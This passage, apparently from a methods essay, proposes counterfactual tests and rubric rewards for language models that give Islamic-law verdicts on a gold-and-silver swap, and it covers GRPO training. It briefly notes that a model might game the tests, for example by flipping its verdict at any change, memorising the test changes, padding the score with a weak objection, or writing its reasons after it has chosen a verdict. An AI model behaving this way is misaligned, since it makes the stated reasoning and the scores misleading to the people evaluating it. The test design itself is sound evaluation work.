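| Cause stated in the first answer | Changed fact | Expected verdict on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both goods are money | Bilal will deliver a token that nobody uses as money | Changes from forbidden to permitted |
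| Usury in money is confined to gold and silver | Amina pays in gold and Bilal will deliver silver | Changes from permitted to forbidden |
| Either cause | Amina and Bilal have different names | Stays the same |

The last row is necessary because models sometimes change their verdict for no good reason, as they did when Sadhu and colleagues reworded a question. Without it, a model could also score well by changing its verdict whenever it noticed a difference. The researcher should ask each version in a new conversation so the model can't see its earlier answer, and should repeat each several times to measure random variation.

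The expected verdict is sometimes unclear. An answer might forbid the swap both because the coins are money and because their prices are too uncertain. If either reason is enough by itself, removing the other should not change the verdict, so the prompt should ask whether each one is enough. Jurists should also agree on the expected verdict before the test, using whichever school's account the answer follows. Otherwise, they may disagree about whether the model failed.

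Adding two changed versions of each question triples the number of answers to generate, even before any repetition. The demand on the jurists' time is a bigger problem, especially if the test becomes part of training, because a model could learn a fixed set of changes and the jurists would have to write new ones. A model that passes might still choose its verdict first and write its reasons afterward. But its verdicts would at least follow its stated cause in the tested cases, which is most of what someone needs to predict its next verdict.

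### Opposing arguments and decisive texts

A rubric can require an answer to present the best case for the other verdict. This makes it harder to omit inconvenient sources, and a jurist reviewing the draft would find the objection useful. None of the training experiments described here tested this requirement. A model could earn the points with a weak objection unless the rubric names the strongest one. The requirement also makes answers longer, and a model that has already chosen its verdict can still write a convincing opposing case.

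Developers can also withhold the reward from any answer whose verdict contradicts a decisive text, however well it scores otherwise. This check takes little work once jurists from every relevant camp have agreed on a short list of such texts, but reaching agreement may take a long time. If the list grows to include disputed interpretations, training will penalize legitimate minority opinions.

Under GRPO, if all 16 answers to a question contradict the text, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Developers would need to add an acceptable example or start with easier questions. The check would do little for most unsettled questions because, as with Amina's swap, no decisive text forbids or permits the act.
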